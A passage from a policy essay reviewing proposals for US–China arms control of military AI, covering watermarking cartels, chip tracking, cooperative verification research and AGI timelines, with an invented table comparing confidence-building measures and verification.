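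Under one proposal, leading states and companies would form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise. Its members could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or record their reasoning in a form that people can read. Companies might join to keep government customers. Similarly, American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

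A cartel would still need intrusive checks, because a state could leave the watermark off a secret system. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest regular audits of military AI and monitoring of the places that develop it, but those audits could expose the same secrets.

Their objection is also stronger against rules about what models do than against limits on computing. Brundage argues that inspectors could track chips from a small number of manufacturers, using a system based partly on nuclear inspections. The collection's editors write that its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, but this overstates their agreement.

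Lamberth and Scharre think a complete ban on military AI is unworkable but that narrower limits may be possible. States might regulate features that outsiders can see, such as the size or payload of an autonomous vehicle. They add that some agreements, such as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, work without formal inspections. Their historical findings suggest that limits on the most powerful AI would be harder to achieve, because states resist giving up weapons with high military value. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, for example, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive arsenals.

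### Verification research as a bridge

Chinese and American scientists could work on verification before their governments settle these disputes. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues assessed whether cooperation between rivals in four areas of technical safety work would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Suitability |
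|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computation a training run used | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side could shape the rules to suit its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner could misuse or sabotage it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Partners could learn how to draw out dangerous abilities | Harder |

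The categories are broad, and how much rivals must reveal depends on the project. Two countries could test models for false or biased answers without revealing much, while work on secure chips might require detailed knowledge of each other's hardware. To guard against a planted flaw in a verification tool, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it openly and paying people to find weaknesses. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observers to use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

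Their assessment covers the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so it can't show that verification research is the best use of scientists' time. The case for this research is that both approaches could use the results. A shared definition of an incident would fill a gap in the American-Chinese incident channel, and a tested way to measure computation would help verify a limit on training. The two sides could also see whether a method worked before relying on it in a treaty, as in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

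Many American and Chinese AI safety researchers already know each other. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### How much time governments have

Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive varied widely in the 2025 collection. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. AI has advanced quickly enough since then to make the longest of these forecasts look doubtful.

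An invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose CBMs take three months to set up and then remove 20 per cent of each month's danger, while verification takes 24 months and then removes another 70 per cent. A score of 1 in the table means removing all the danger from one month.

| Plan | Over 18 months | Over 36 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMs only | 3 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Verification only | 0 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
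| CBMs now, verification work from month 12 | 3 | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Both now | 3 | 15 | 36.6 |

If the critical period ends within 18 months, only the CBMs help. If it lasts three years, verification helps more despite its late start, but beginning work on verification a year late eliminates its entire benefit. The example assumes that every month is equally dangerous. If more powerful AI makes later months more dangerous, verification becomes more valuable, provided it is ready in time.

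High stakes also favour verification. If a betrayal would be catastrophic, talks alone are unlikely to give Arden enough confidence to hold back.

Some verification could begin sooner than the example assumes, since Scher and Thiergart expected chip registers, inspections and staff interviews to take less than a year. If Brundage's forecast is right, governments that want verified limits in time will have to rely on these quicker methods.
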